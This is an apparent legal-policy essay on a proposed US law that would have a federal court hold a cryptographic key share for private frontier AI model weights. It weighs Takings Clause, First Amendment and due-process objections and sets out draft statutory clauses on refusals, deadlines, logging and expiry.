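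The government's best reply is that a required share limits what the owner can do but doesn't let officials enter the company or use the model. Courts usually judge such limits by weighing the owner's loss and reasonable expectations against the character of the government's action, and owners seldom win under that test. The inspections that a key-share law would need should also be defensible, because the Court made an exception in *Cedar Point* for reasonable safety inspections tied to a licence.

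This reply is much weaker for escrow. If officials could open the weights and run the model for their own purposes, they would be using the company's property, which looks more like taking the raisins. A required share is therefore safer under the Takings Clause, and it also gives officials less power.

The location of the equipment could also affect whether the statute causes a taking. In 1982 the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a cable company's small boxes and wires on an apartment building. To avoid a similar claim, Congress should keep the government's machine in a government building and let the company own everything on its own premises.

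The Takings Clause would give a company little protection against regulators who stall. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a three-week wait for a key would rarely justify compensation. Congress would have to deal with short delays in the statute itself. It could also promise compensation for long refusals that were not the company's fault. That promise would make it harder to persuade a judge to block the whole scheme.

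### Are weights speech?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects software as speech, let alone weights. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s dispute over export controls on an encryption program. An appeals panel treated the source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, but did not extend that protection to the version a machine runs. The ruling isn't binding, because the court later withdrew it.

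*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein 2024) describes weights as mainly instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes them and that even experts can barely interpret them.

The First Amendment objection is that a language model produces language, and the Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. If an official stops the model from loading, users lose text they wanted to read. This objection is reasonable for a public chatbot but much weaker when executives want to load a secret model for themselves, since they aren't publishing anything. Most of the legal debate concerns companies that want to publish their weights, while key shares are for weights that a company keeps private. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin,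 2026), for example, argues that the Court's rulings leave a narrow path for regulating open-weight models.

Since the answer is uncertain, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building speech protections into any licensing scheme. Mark and Scher list four that courts require when officials license speech:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
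- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

Some of these requirements come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. They would also limit a custodian's power to bargain, so Congress should want them even if weights turn out not to be speech.

A court would judge the law more strictly if the grounds for refusal concerned the content of a model's output. The government would then need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. An important reason and a rule that fits it reasonably well would be enough if the grounds concerned only who may load a model, where and with what safeguards. Preventing a seizure of power should satisfy either test. Refusing a model because of output that criticises the president would fail both, and Lawfare argues that a regulator who rejected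 every safety certification without reading it would also lose in court.

Reporting duties might also raise First Amendment problems, because courts sometimes treat compelled disclosure as compelled speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California disclosure law that xAI had challenged. But according to Lawfare, the judge warned that xAI might still win, and the case was on appeal. Confidential reports to a court would probably be easier to defend than public statements.

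### What due process requires

The government must also use a fair procedure before it deprives a company of property. Courts decide what is fair by weighing the importance of what the company would lose, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest, including the burden of a better procedure.

A company with a model already running has a stronger claim than one that has just trained a new model. The Supreme Court has held that a person needs a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to a benefit, which is more than a hope of getting it. Mark and Scher therefore advise Congress to specify when a developer's entitlement begins and to make licences lapse unless the developer renews them.

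Once someone has an entitlement, the government must normally hold a hearing before taking it away. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia had suspended an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without considering whether the driver was likely to be at fault. The Court required a hearing on likely fault before a suspension. Emergencies are an exception, and in 1908 the Court let Chicago seize and destroy spoiled food before hearing from its owner.

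For a key share, this means renewals should normally continue until a hearing is over. In an emergency, the custodian could stop them at once, but should have to give written reasons and appear before a judge within a few days. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the secretary explains why the danger is too urgent to wait.

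The person deciding must also be impartial, so an official who has just asked the company for a favour should not rule on its request.

### The clauses

A statute that met these requirements might contain the following clauses. The numbers are suggestions.

| Subject | What the statute would say | Nearest existing text |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Covers all private copies of models above a training threshold, including those for internal use and models derived from them | FRONTIER Act |
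| Holder | A federal court holds the whole government share, split among judges; nobody else in government may keep a copy | None |
| Decisions | Judges decide on new models, new sites, large expansions and changes to the code that handles weights; a machine grants routine renewals | None |
| Grounds for refusal | A closed list, with written facts and the burden on whoever opposes the request | FRONTIER Act's written findings |
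| Unrelated conditions | Void, and the company can sue | FRONTIER Act's right to sue over unauthorised restrictions |
| Time limits | 72 hours for a decision and seven days for an appeal; silence approves renewals only | Kill Switch Act's five-day limit |
| Logs | Record every request, reply and delay, and every official contact about a pending request | None |
| Reports to Congress | Each refusal within three days, to members of both parties, and a summary every six months | FRONTIER Act |
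| Evasion | Prison for knowingly keeping a spare key or an unencrypted copy; protection for employees who report one | FRONTIER Act's prison terms of up to 10 years |
| Expiry | After seven years, with rules for models that are still locked | AI Risk Evaluation Act |

The grounds for refusal are the hardest clause to write. A clause that allowed refusal "to prevent a seizure of power" would state the purpose, but a president could apply it to any company that helped an opponent. A list of facts that a judge can check would be safer. The court could refuse if independent auditors had not examined the model, if the software did not log how people used it, or if only a handful of executives could see those logs. It could also refuse if someone presented sworn evidence of a planned crime. This list would stop fewer plots than a general power to refuse, because a careful plotter could meet all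 the technical conditions, but officials would find it much harder to invent a reason for refusing.

Congress would have to write a ban on unrelated conditions into the statute, because the existing rules are too narrow. Under the building-permit cases, a condition must relate to the harm the project would cause and be roughly proportionate to it. Those cases concern demands for land or money, and they don't clearly cover an official who wants a company to drop a customer or change its model's politics. The statute could make any condition invalid unless it appeared in the written decision and addressed one of the grounds the statute lists.

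Officials might still make such demands over the phone. In formal agency hearings, federal law already requires officials to put improper private contacts on the public record. A key-share law could require a note, filed the same day, from anyone in government who contacts the company or the court about a pending request. If only the attorney general could enforce this rule, a president could block enforcement, so the company should also be able to sue over violations.

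The expiry clause needs care because the encryption would outlast the law. If the government's share passed to the company on the last day, executives would no longer be restrained, and a president could help a friendly company by vetoing an extension. If the court kept the share but lost its authority to use it, the company would be locked out of its own models. Congress could instead let the court keep its powers over already locked models for two more years and exempt new models. That would give a later Congress time to renew the law and give companies a date by which they would get their keys back.
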